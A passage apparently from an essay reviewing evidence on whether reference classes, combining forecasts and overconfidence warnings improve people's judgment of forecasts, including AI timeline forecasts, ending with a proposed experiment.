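An experiment with students gives some reason to think that ordinary readers can benefit from asking how similar forecasts turned out. Flyvbjerg reports that a group of new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of the others in their subject. A second group first answered questions about their own and the other students' entrance scores, and their ratings were 20% lower. Both groups already had this information, but the students seem to have used it only when prompted. The evidence is indirect, because they were judging themselves and not a technology.

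Combining a forecast with outside evidence also has some support. In Bordley's simulations (2014), which Cantarelli and colleagues describe, combining a model's forecast with a reference class gave smaller errors than using either alone. Because the decisions were simulated, the result shows that combining can work when the weights are sensible, but not that readers will choose sensible weights.

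Warning people about overconfidence does little by itself. Kahneman and Tversky cite research by Alpert and Raiffa, who told people that their ranges were too narrow and urged them to give wider ones, with little effect. Kahneman and Tversky called their own procedure a suggestion and had not tested it systematically.

There seems to be no direct evidence that the other steps help. PBL's explanation of what NUSAP is for doesn't show that filling in an entry makes people's beliefs more accurate. Nobody seems to have tested whether changing a model's inputs, or doing the calculation that led to 27%, helps people judge AI dates. Researchers could test the procedure within a year by giving two groups the same forecasts about AI test scores and company revenue, teaching it to only one group, and scoring both groups' probabilities when the results came in.
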